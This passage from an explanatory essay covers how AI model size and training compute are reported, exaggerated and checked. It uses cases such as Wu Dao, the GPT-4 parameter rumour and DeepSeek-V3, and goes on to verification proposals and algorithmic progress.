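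These limits matter little if BaGuaLu is judged as a test of a computer. The team had to spread the parameters over an entire supercomputer and keep tens of millions of cores working together. At two bytes each, the parameters alone take up about 350 terabytes. The paper reports whether the machine could hold and update such a network, but its speed measurements don't show how well the network would write or reason.

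Press coverage reported the test as if it had produced a finished model. The South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first with 'brain-scale' AI model* (2022) began by reporting that, according to Chinese scientists, the machine had run a model "as sophisticated as a human brain". It then said the team had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters, rivalling the number of synapses in the brain.

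The comparison with the brain rests only on the numbers of parameters and synapses. A human brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. A parameter loosely resembles a synapse because it sets how strongly one part of a network affects another. But a network has as many parameters before training, when their values are random, as after, so matching the brain's number of synapses is no sign of sophistication. The researchers themselves had put "brain scale" in their title, but the newspaper's claim of sophistication goes well beyond their measurements.

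Specialists also had trouble distinguishing the size of model a system could train from the size it had trained. In their table, Ding and Xiao list BaGuaLu at 14.5 trillion parameters and note that the system was "able to train up to 174T", but in their text they write that the alliance trained a model with 174 trillion.

### The rumour about GPT-4

The best-known false count was for GPT-4, an American model. In August 2021 Wired quoted Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, as saying that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. He attributed the figure to conversations with OpenAI and said the model would not be ready for several years. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4* describes how the number then spread. Its writer had helped to spread it and later published the essay as an apology.

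In September 2021 the writer published an article with a headline presenting it as fact that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters. The writer had dropped Feldman's "about" and, in the text, changed his "several years" to "a few years". The article drew about 100,000 views. Soon afterwards Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the number at an online meetup but asked the audience not to publish what he said. The writer waited until April 2022 to report the denial, and also added a correction to the original article.

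The rumour continued despite the correction, and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, social media users shared pictures showing GPT-3 as a small circle beside an enormous one for GPT-4. Two such posts alone reached five million views. In January 2023 an interviewer asked Altman about a viral post that gave the 100-trillion figure, and he called it "complete bullshit", Futurism reported. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the picture, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*.

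Feldman had a commercial interest in very large models. In the same month as his remark, Cerebras (2021) announced what it called the world's first "brain-scale" AI system, which it said could support models of over 120 trillion parameters on a single machine. The announcement described parameters as "synapse equivalents" and put the human brain at about 100 trillion, the same number that Feldman gave for GPT-4. He may still have given the figure in good faith, because he misunderstood a conversation about long-term plans or, as The Algorithmic Bridge suggests, had a later model in mind.

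A calculation of training compute would have given readers a reason for doubt. A dense model with 100 trillion parameters, trained on no more text than GPT-3, would need

6 × (100 × 10^12) × (300 × 10^9) = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

That is more than 500 times GPT-3's training compute and nine times Epoch AI's later estimate for GPT-4. The calculation would not have ruled out a mixture of experts, since BaGuaLu shows that a model of that size can have only about 2 billion active parameters. But the parameter count of such a model would not have justified the excitement.

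### Who gained from large numbers

Laboratories had practical reasons to publicise high parameter counts. Du observed that the "big numbers" of models from the Beijing Academy and OpenAI attract attention, which helps with hiring and business development. Tang's team had founded a start-up, Zhipu.AI, to develop commercial uses of its models. Huang Tiejun, the academy's head, told Du that only the few biggest and best-performing models would eventually succeed commercially.

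But the academy's leaders may well have believed that size mattered. Its chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, said at the launch that the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, was "big models and big computer". That was a reasonable reading of the research in mid-2021, almost a year before Chinchilla. Ding and Xiao themselves used parameter counts as a rough proxy for performance when they compared Chinese and Western models, and they report that the race to build larger models slowed after Chinchilla.

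Government funding is a weaker explanation. According to VentureBeat, Beijing gave the academy 340 million yuan (about $53 million) in 2018 and 2019, and an official promised in 2019 that the support would continue. Both came before the first Wu Dao. This shows that the academy depended on public money and had reason to impress its funders, but no document links the money to a parameter count.

National pride had a clearer role in these announcements. Ding and Xiao describe Chinese press releases and conference talks that stressed that Chinese models were superior to Western ones. They quote an expert from the academy who compared the training of large models to "an arms race in AI" and spoke of a duty to release Chinese ones. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) presented Wu Dao's record as a sign of China's ambition to lead the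 world in AI. Wu Dao's parameter count was just as useful to Americans who wanted more public spending on research. VentureBeat concluded from the launch that the United States had work to do to close "the AI gap" with other powers.

BaGuaLu gave the builders of the new Sunway supercomputer a demanding way to demonstrate it. The South China Morning Post reported that the result put the machine on a par with Frontier, the American supercomputer that had just been named the world's most powerful. The researchers do not seem to have sought this coverage. The team member who confirmed the presentation to the newspaper asked for anonymity because the subject was sensitive.

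In 2021, some people who followed AI research suspected that high parameter counts had become a goal in themselves. In an online discussion of Wu Dao, one commenter hypothesized that researchers were in an arms race over parameter counts, with funding agencies backing whichever project promised the most, but admitted to not having looked into it enough to be confident. Another participant pointed out that parameter count and computation can grow separately in a mixture-of-experts model. This participant called FLOPs "the harder-to-fake metric" but recommended tracking both. Someone else argued that a high count was still a sign of money and engineering skill.

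Wu Dao's design fits the hypothesis but does not prove it. By the estimate above, the model would have matched the record 1.6 trillion parameters of Google's Switch Transformer with about 440 experts. The other 40 of its 480 experts took it past that record and added almost no computation per token. The team may have added them to get the record, or it may have chosen 480 because the number suited its hardware. Nobody has published evidence of how it decided.

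The disclosures also suggest that the teams did not intend to deceive. The BaGuaLu paper gives the number of layers and experts, and Lin and colleagues openly described M6-10T's sparse design and copied layers. The academy promoted FastMoE at the Wu Dao launch, so the use of experts was public knowledge, although there was no clear account of the largest model. The academy probably would not have promoted the software that made the model sparse if it had wanted to pass the model off as dense.

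These errors had different causes. The figure for GPT-4 was false, and only OpenAI could correct it authoritatively. The totals for Wu Dao and BaGuaLu were probably true, but comparing them with GPT-3's was misleading because the first two models were sparse and GPT-3 was dense. Announcing the number of active parameters alongside the total would have prevented most of the confusion. The descriptions "ten times more powerful" and "as sophisticated as a human brain" were reporting errors that journalists could have avoided by asking for test results.

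### Why the leading laboratories stopped publishing counts

OpenAI had publicised GPT-3's parameter count but released GPT-4 in March 2023 without giving one. The GPT-4 technical report cited competition and safety as reasons for omitting the model's size, training compute and details of the data.

A month later, Altman spoke against using parameter counts at all. At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said he thought the era of giant models was ending and that "we'll make them better in other ways" (Fortune, 2023). He wanted the field to focus on increasing capability, whether that took fewer parameters or several smaller models working together. TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reports that he compared the focus on parameter counts to the gigahertz race of the 1990s and early 2000s, when chip makers competed on clock speed,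 the number of cycles a processor completes per second. Clock speed was easy to advertise but became a poor guide to how fast a computer worked.

Altman had an interest in playing down parameter counts. OpenAI had just withheld the count for its own model, and Fortune noted that the high cost of very large models probably influenced his view. His prediction was only partly right. Developers did find other ways to improve their models, but some of the largest models of 2026 have more parameters than Wu Dao 2.0, and their makers still advertise the totals.

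Some developers, including Moonshot with Kimi K3, mostly release open-weight models, so anyone can check the models' parameter counts. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have generally published neither parameter counts nor training compute for their leading closed models since 2023, so outsiders have had to estimate both.

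## Why training compute is harder to overstate, and how outsiders check it

The compute of a training run is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Each factor in a training compute estimate has a physical limit or a cost. A chip cannot run faster than its peak speed, which the manufacturer publishes. Utilisation cannot exceed 100% and in practice stays far below it, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50%. The number of chips and the training time have no fixed limit, but every hour on every chip costs money, and the machines need housing and power.

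A developer who claims ten times the compute it used must claim either ten times the chip-hours or a speed its chips cannot reach. Chip-hours on that scale leave traces outsiders can look for, such as large purchases, new buildings and grid connections. Idle parameters, by contrast, can raise a model's parameter count while needing little more than storage. This is the reasoning behind the remark in the Wu Dao discussion that FLOPs are harder to fake. Developers can still publish false compute figures, so the reliability of those figures depends largely on how well outsiders can check them.

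### Two ways to estimate training compute

Outsiders can estimate training compute by counting the operations a model needed, using the rule of six with its active parameters and training tokens. They can also estimate it from the developer's hardware by multiplying the four quantities above. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when a developer has published enough detail, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation.

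Its example of the hardware method is ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, had trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, which could mean 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day or 250 chips for ten. Epoch AI assumed that the chips worked with 16-bit numbers, for which a V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and that utilisation was 30%:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

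If a developer publishes enough for both methods, outsiders can check one estimate against the other. Dividing the number of operations by the chip-seconds gives the average speed per chip during the run. If that speed is above the chip's peak speed, at least one of the published numbers is wrong. If it is a small fraction of the peak, the chips stood idle for much of the time or the operations were undercounted.

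### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked example

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its model DeepSeek-V3 for both methods. In its technical report, DeepSeek (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, in a cluster of 2,048. The check takes three lines:

operations: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

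chip-seconds: 2.664 million × 3,600 ≈ 9.6 × 10^9

average speed: (3.3 × 10^24) / (9.6 × 10^9) ≈ 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip

The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 adapted to export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that it has slower links between chips and is slower at high-precision arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses. The right comparison is therefore the H100's peak speed, which Nvidia lists as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk. An Nvidia datasheet (2024) explains that such figures assume sparsity, a feature that speeds up the chip when many of the stored numbers are zero, and that the speed is half as high without it. The usable peak is about 989 trillion FLOP/s, and DeepSeek's chips averaged 35% of it, which is a normal utilisation.

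Using total parameters instead of active ones gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP and an average speed of about 6,200 trillion FLOP/s per chip, more than six times the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip is twice as fast, but this speed is still three times the 8-bit peak. So the chips cannot have used all 671 billion parameters on every token.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the speed directly and reported 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 38.9% of the 16-bit peak. This is higher than the 343 trillion estimate because they included attention, counting 250 billion FLOP per token instead of the 222 billion given by the rule of six. Multiplying 250 billion by the number of tokens and dividing by the chip-seconds gives 386 trillion, almost exactly what they measured. Both papers come from DeepSeek, so the agreement shows that the company's records are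 consistent but doesn't independently confirm them.

DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight model, so outsiders can confirm its parameter counts. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the size of every component, and these figures reproduce both totals.

 

Each expert has 44 million parameters, and a token uses nine of them in each of 58 layers:

experts: 44 million × 9 × 58 ≈ 23.0 billion

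attention: 187 million × 61 layers ≈ 11.4 billion

three layers without experts, and the output step: ≈ 2.1 billion

The sum is 36.5 billion, which matches the reported 37 billion once the input embedding is included. Only the token count and the chip-hours depend on DeepSeek's own reporting. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tested those figures independently with general formulas, which predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours for the model, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for all stages of training.

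If DeepSeek had exaggerated its training compute tenfold, it would have claimed 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. To use that much at the same speed, it would have needed its 2,048 chips for about 18 months, or about 20,000 chips for 54 days. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumes, this would have cost about $53 million. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power draw from the power of each chip, adding 82% for the rest of the server and then 8% for cooling and other losses. At 700 watts per chip, the 2,048 chips would draw about 2.8 megawatts, and 20,000 chips would draw about 28.

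### Published figures that fail the check

The same arithmetic exposes errors in published tables. Ding and Xiao list training compute for most of the 26 Chinese models in their survey, usually with the hardware beside it. The table below tests four of their figures.

| Model | Compute listed | Result of the check | Size of the discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 3.0 | 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by operations | about 9,400 times too low |
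| GLM-130B | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP by operations | about 7 times too low |
| Taiyi-Stable Diffusion | 2.55 × 10^22 FLOP | at most 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP on the listed hardware | at least 7 times too high |
| PanGu-α | 5.83 × 10^22 FLOP | 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP by operations | within 20% |

Baidu's paper *ERNIE 3.0* (2021) gives 10 billion parameters, 375 billion training tokens and 384 V100 chips. At peak speed, those chips would perform 2.4 × 10^18 operations in 50 seconds. To perform the number of operations estimated by the rule of six, they would need more than five days at peak speed, or about 18 days at 30% utilisation.

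The GLM-130B entry seems to come from a misreading. Ding and Xiao list "96 Nvidia A100 GPUs for 2 months", but *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes 96 servers with eight A100s each, or 768 chips. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so 96 of them running for 60 days at 30% utilisation would perform 4.7 × 10^22 operations, almost exactly the listed figure. Other entries use the same calculation. For the image-and-text model WenLan 2.0, 112 A100s running for ten days at 30% utilisation would perform 9.1 × 10^21 FLOP, and the table lists 9.0 × 10^21.

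The two methods agree reasonably well for GLM-130B when the right number of chips is used. Training it on 400 billion tokens took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 25% of what 768 chips could do in 60 days. Zeng and colleagues reported 32.5% utilisation while the model was training, and they lost some of the 60 days to hardware failures.

Taiyi's figure is too high for 32 A100s running for 100 hours, even at full speed. It may include training the English image generator that Taiyi adapted, while the hardware column covers only the adaptation. The check can also help settle the conflict between the two figures for ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Ding and Xiao write that training used 2,048 V100s for 28 days. The 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in their text would require 51% utilisation, which is high but possible. The 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP in their table would require only 7%, so the figure in the text is more likely to be right.

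These were mistakes by analysts who had no reason to exaggerate, and most of them made the models look smaller. A reader could find the mistakes only because the developers had published details of their chips, tokens and parameters.

### How developers can inflate a compute figure

Training compute measures how much calculation was done, including calculation that achieved nothing. Zeng and colleagues made more than 30 failed attempts at training a model of about 100 billion parameters before the run that produced GLM-130B. A developer could also run useless calculations to report a larger total, but these would cost as much per operation as real training, so few developers would have a reason to do it.

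Developers can raise the reported figure more easily by changing what they count. To save memory, they often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. This repeated forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6. Zeng and colleagues reported that the chips training GLM-130B ran at 43.3% of their peak with the repeated work included and 32.5% without it, which matches the ratio of 8 FLOP to 6.

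The choice of peak speed makes a bigger difference. Multiplying chip-hours by an advertised speed without accounting for utilisation gives a number far above the computation actually performed. The following figures are all for the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Rule of six with active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek's own count per token, with attention | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
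| Chip-hours × usable 16-bit peak | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chip-hours × advertised 8-bit peak, with sparsity | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Rule of six with total parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

Using the advertised 8-bit speed gives more than eleven times the figure from the rule of six, with no extra chips. A developer can therefore overstate compute tenfold without the hardware to match, unless readers insist on a realistic speed. Readers are still better off with compute figures than with parameter counts, because they can use the number of chip-hours to see that the two highest figures in the table are impossible or require perfect utilisation. A parameter count of 671 billion is correct but gives them no information about the work behind it.

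### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million included

Developers also choose where a training run begins and ends, and this makes it easier to understate compute than to overstate it. DeepSeek's cost figure is the best-known example. Its report breaks the training of V3 into three stages:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
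| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated directly below the table that the figures cover only the official training run and leave out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The excluded work included tests of its 8-bit training method, which Zhao and colleagues mention were run on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before the final run. DeepSeek also used one of its R1 reasoning models to teach V3 during post-training, and the table has no line for training that model.

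The price is also an assumption. It represents two months' rent, and owning a cluster costs much more. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the network alone costs about $4,390 per connection in a cluster of this type. At one connection per chip, the network for 2,048 chips would cost about $9 million, more than the whole reported cost of training.

Other writers then compared the figure with numbers that may have included different costs. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek's "$5–6M" with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o and concludes that DeepSeek is cost-efficient. If the larger figure includes research, staff or hardware purchases, the comparison exaggerates the difference. The dispute is therefore mostly about how to interpret the $5.6 million. The chip-hours behind it pass the check above, and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is a sound estimate for the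 final pre-training run, though a poor one for all the compute DeepSeek needed to develop the model.

Outsiders have little chance of detecting an omission like this unless the developer discloses it. They can question an inflated total if they can't find the chips it would have required, but a low total is compatible with any number of unreported experiments. A model that performs much better than its stated compute would suggest may have had more training than its developer reported, but it may also have better data, a better design or have been trained on a stronger model's outputs.

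### Estimates for developers that publish nothing

For closed models, Epoch AI looks for partial evidence and grades each estimate by how far wrong it might be. The grades are 90% intervals:

- *confident*: within a factor of 3, for figures that the developer reports or that need only a mild assumption, such as a utilisation between 30 and 50%
- *likely*: within a factor of 10, for cases with further ambiguity. For the medical model MedBERT, the developers gave the chip and the training time but not the number format, which could change the result fourfold.
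- *speculative*: within a factor of about 31, for estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported quantities

GPT-4 belongs in the last group because Epoch AI worked from second-hand reports about the chips and training time. Epoch AI's central estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a range from about 6 × 10^23 (twice GPT-3's compute) to 6 × 10^26.

The historical trend gives some reason to trust the middle of that range. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute of leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-3, the largest model in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, would have used between 1 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The check is not fully independent, because the trend data run to May 2024, after GPT-4's release. But growth before GPT-3 was between 3.2- and 6.9-fold a year, depending on the choice of models, and those rates would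 give roughly 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which also includes the estimate.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would match the model's score. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only comparison models that were at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3. This method assumes that compute and performance are correlated, so Epoch AI warns against using its results as evidence of that correlation.

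Power is a more physical kind of evidence. According to its *Estimation* page for computing clusters, Epoch AI sometimes infers a cluster's speed from its power capacity and the type of chip it most likely contains, and marks the result as less certain. Such an estimate gives an upper limit on what a developer could have trained there, but it doesn't show how much of the cluster went to one model, because the same chips may also run finished models for customers.

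Across the field, growth in the components of compute is also consistent with growth in total compute. Epoch AI estimated that chips in leading training runs became 1.41 times faster each year, while the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 and training time by a factor of 1.53. For the models with all three values, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, compared with 4.17 for the compute figures in the database. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because Epoch AI calculates some of its compute figures from the hardware. The evidence is weakest for utilisation, for which Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models.

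### Proposals for accounting and verification

A common standard would remove much of developers' freedom to choose which compute to count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for writing one. They want rules that are hard to game and that different companies and countries can apply in the same way. They also want to avoid penalising safety work, because developers would have a reason to do less of it if compute used to make a model safer counted towards a threshold. Existing laws have their own counting rules, which differ in what they include.

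A standard specifies what a developer should report, but someone still has to check the report. Cloud companies are in a good position to do this because they rent chips to developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that they measure how much compute each customer uses. Even if a provider doesn't know what a customer is doing, that total is an upper bound on any single training run on its machines, so a customer whose total is below a threshold can't have crossed it there. Few customers of any provider have access to enough chips to train a leading model, so the provider would need to watch only those few closely. The total is not an upper bound if a customer splits a run across several providers or uses its own chips.

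Research on international agreements goes further, because governments would have to check rivals who may be hiding something. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes accounting for all large-scale AI compute, so that permitted activities explain all of it. This addresses understatement, because chip-hours that a developer leaves out of one run must either appear elsewhere in the accounts or remain unexplained, which is a warning sign. According to the paper, accounting for compute would be less intrusive than accounting for resources such as electrical power or algorithms.

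*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes several tools for verifying training compute. Data centres would keep a register of the work their chips do, and a data centre that both sides trust would repeat part of the declared work to confirm that it took place. Repeating a small, unpredictable portion takes much less computation than repeating the whole run, but could still expose a false entry. Operators could also make large training runs impossible on some chips by grouping them in small pods, with outside connections too slow for the pods to exchange the parameter adjustments needed to train a model together. Special hardware could monitor what each chip is doing.

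The first steps are the most practical now because cloud companies already measure usage for billing, and anyone can divide operations by chip-seconds. Registers and repeated runs would require data-centre operators to cooperate and disclose sensitive information, and both sides would have to trust any monitoring hardware. For now, outsiders depend mainly on what developers publish and on evidence about chips, buildings and power.

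### Guessing a hidden parameter count

Parameter counts leave fewer physical traces than training compute does. Outsiders can estimate them from the price and speed at which a company offers its model, since a larger model costs more to run. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because price and speed also depend on the company's chips, software and profit margin.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to infer size from knowledge instead. A model can work out the answer to many questions by reasoning, but it has to have stored the year in which an obscure museum opened. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about two to four bits of such information per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, put them to models of known size, and fitted a line:

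accuracy = a × log10(parameters) + b

Solving for the parameter count gives an estimate for any closed model that answers the same questions. The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread widely on social media.

Small errors in accuracy can greatly change the estimated size. In the revised paper, a tenfold increase in size raises accuracy by 15.9 percentage points, so an error of five points about doubles or halves the estimate.

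*sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found two serious problems. Li subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero, contrary to what the paper said. Small models guess wrongly more often, so this raised their scores most and flattened the line relating score to model size. With a flatter line, a high score produces a much larger size estimate. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers in the answer key. Some asked about a researcher who shared a name with others, and one asked when Oxford was founded, though historians could defend several dates.

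Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. The reanalysis presents this as evidence that the method is unreliable and warns against treating 1.5 trillion as the true size. One reader pointed out that the corrected scoring fits the open models less well. The corrections also did not improve every estimate for models of known size, though they did improve the one for Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. The original method gave 3.1 trillion and the corrected one 680 billion.

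Li replied that the criticisms were fair and that AI agents had produced the paper and code in about four days. Li then tried different scoring rules and sets of comparison models, and the estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 doubtful questions. It now estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and notes that estimates above one trillion rest on only two comparison models. The estimates also depend on how often a model refuses to answer. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus falls from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes this drop to more frequent refusals and treats such figures as lower bounds.

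On paper, these bands are narrower than the range for GPT-4's compute, so compute is not necessarily easier to estimate than parameter count when a developer is secretive. But compute estimates can draw on more than one source of evidence, such as new information about a cluster's chips or power, while the knowledge test relies only on the model's answers. Even an exact parameter count would not determine training compute. Li's method mainly tracks total parameters, and recent mixture-of-experts models use 3 to 10% of theirs on each token. If GPT-5.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters and a similar design, its active count could be 45 to 150 billion, and the number of training tokens would still be unknown.

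## What training compute leaves out

Two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. It took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier but scores much higher on the MMLU exam questions. By 2025 OpenAI had better methods and data, and it also trained the newer model to reason before answering, but a FLOP total doesn't reflect these differences.

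### Better algorithms and data

The training compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen over time, a trend usually called algorithmic progress. The name is a little misleading because better data account for part of the fall, and possibly most of it. In an early example, Chinchilla beat Gopher with about the same compute because DeepMind had found a better balance between parameter count and the amount of training text.

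Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of this progress. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model. Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of these numbers as its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They then related capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

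e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on which models are used to estimate k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives a factor of 20. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1 (no progress) and 50.

Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3× to 60× a year. The top of that range comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For each of a series of ability levels, MIRI fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. The median line implies 16× a year, and a weighted average across the levels implies 60×.

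Trend lines for the compute needed to reach a given level of performance often rest on only a few models, which can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. The review's best guess is that it falls by a factor of 10 a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

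A factor of 10 is hard to explain by new algorithms alone, since the leading models of 2025 still had much in common with those of 2019. One explanation is better data, since developers now filter web text heavily and add large amounts of text written by other models. Another is that some inventions help more as models grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. At 10^15 FLOP the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same loss, and at 3 × 10^16 FLOP it needed 26 times less. If the trend holds up to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain is more than 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from the switch to transformers and Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters.

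On this account, much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from a few old ones, which help more as developers buy more compute. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the largest figure is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. The scale effect also can't easily explain why models improved so much in 2025, when the training compute of the best ones grew little.

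### Effective compute

Some researchers try to correct for better methods by using effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

If a developer used 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and methods had become ten times as efficient since 2025, its effective compute would be 10^27 FLOP. That is how much it would have needed to get the same result with 2025 methods.

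Effective compute is closer to what people want to know, but it is much harder to check, because efficiency gains don't leave physical traces as a training run does. Analysts have to infer the gains from benchmark scores and from compute estimates that may be wrong. The review's interval of 2 to 50 times a year compounds to 4 to 2,500 times over two years, which is almost as wide as the range for Epoch AI's least certain estimates of training compute. Any uncertainty about the training compute itself adds to this. A company could also claim a large gain from a secret method, and outsiders would have little basis for disputing it.

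Effective compute also needs a reference point, because no single multiplier captures the gain from better methods. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs, for example, grew with scale. If an analyst derives the multiplier from a model's test results, the model's effective compute largely restates those results in another unit, so it can't serve as independent evidence of why the model did well.

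### Post-training

Adding pre-training and post-training compute into one total can be misleading because it treats an operation in one stage as equal to an operation in the other. In a 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind illustrated this by comparing two OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while o1-high, a reasoning model, scored 77%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1-high scored 95%. The writers estimated that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and argued that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

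The comparison assumes that OpenAI made o1 by training GPT-4o further. Both this assumption and the comparison's figure for the extra compute are best guesses, because OpenAI has published neither. The gain also isn't due to training alone. o1-high is a reasoning model that writes out long chains of working before it answers, so it used more inference compute on each question.

The article's second case is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The article estimates that this took a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. If pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the figure for DeepSeek-V3, then the reinforcement learning took about twice GPT-3's entire training compute. Contest problems suit reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check the answers,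 so other abilities may have improved less.

Post-training could improve models with little added compute because developers had previously used so little on it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Compute for reasoning training then grew roughly tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in six to ten months. After that, scaling up reasoning training would take almost as much compute as scaling up the whole run, and total training compute would start to rise again.

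### Compute outside the counted run

A developer can also use computation from someone else's training run, or from an earlier one of its own. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student often learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token that actually followed.

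DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Including BERT's own training brings the total to about 103%, plus whatever compute BERT used to produce its outputs. A developer starting from nothing would have needed all of this, but one that already had BERT needed only the 3%. Adding the larger model's training compute to the total for every model distilled from it would also count that compute many times over, since a developer can distil several models from the same one. Meta, for example, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Developers can also distil from another company's models, and American officials and companies have accused Chinese developers of doing so.

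Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, raises the same problem. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text from GPT-4o. According to the joint article, generating this text took about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, though the article describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme case. The computation required depends on the size of the model that writes the text. Per active parameter, writing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so if the writing model has three times as many active parameters as the model being trained, writing a token takes about as much computation as training on it once.

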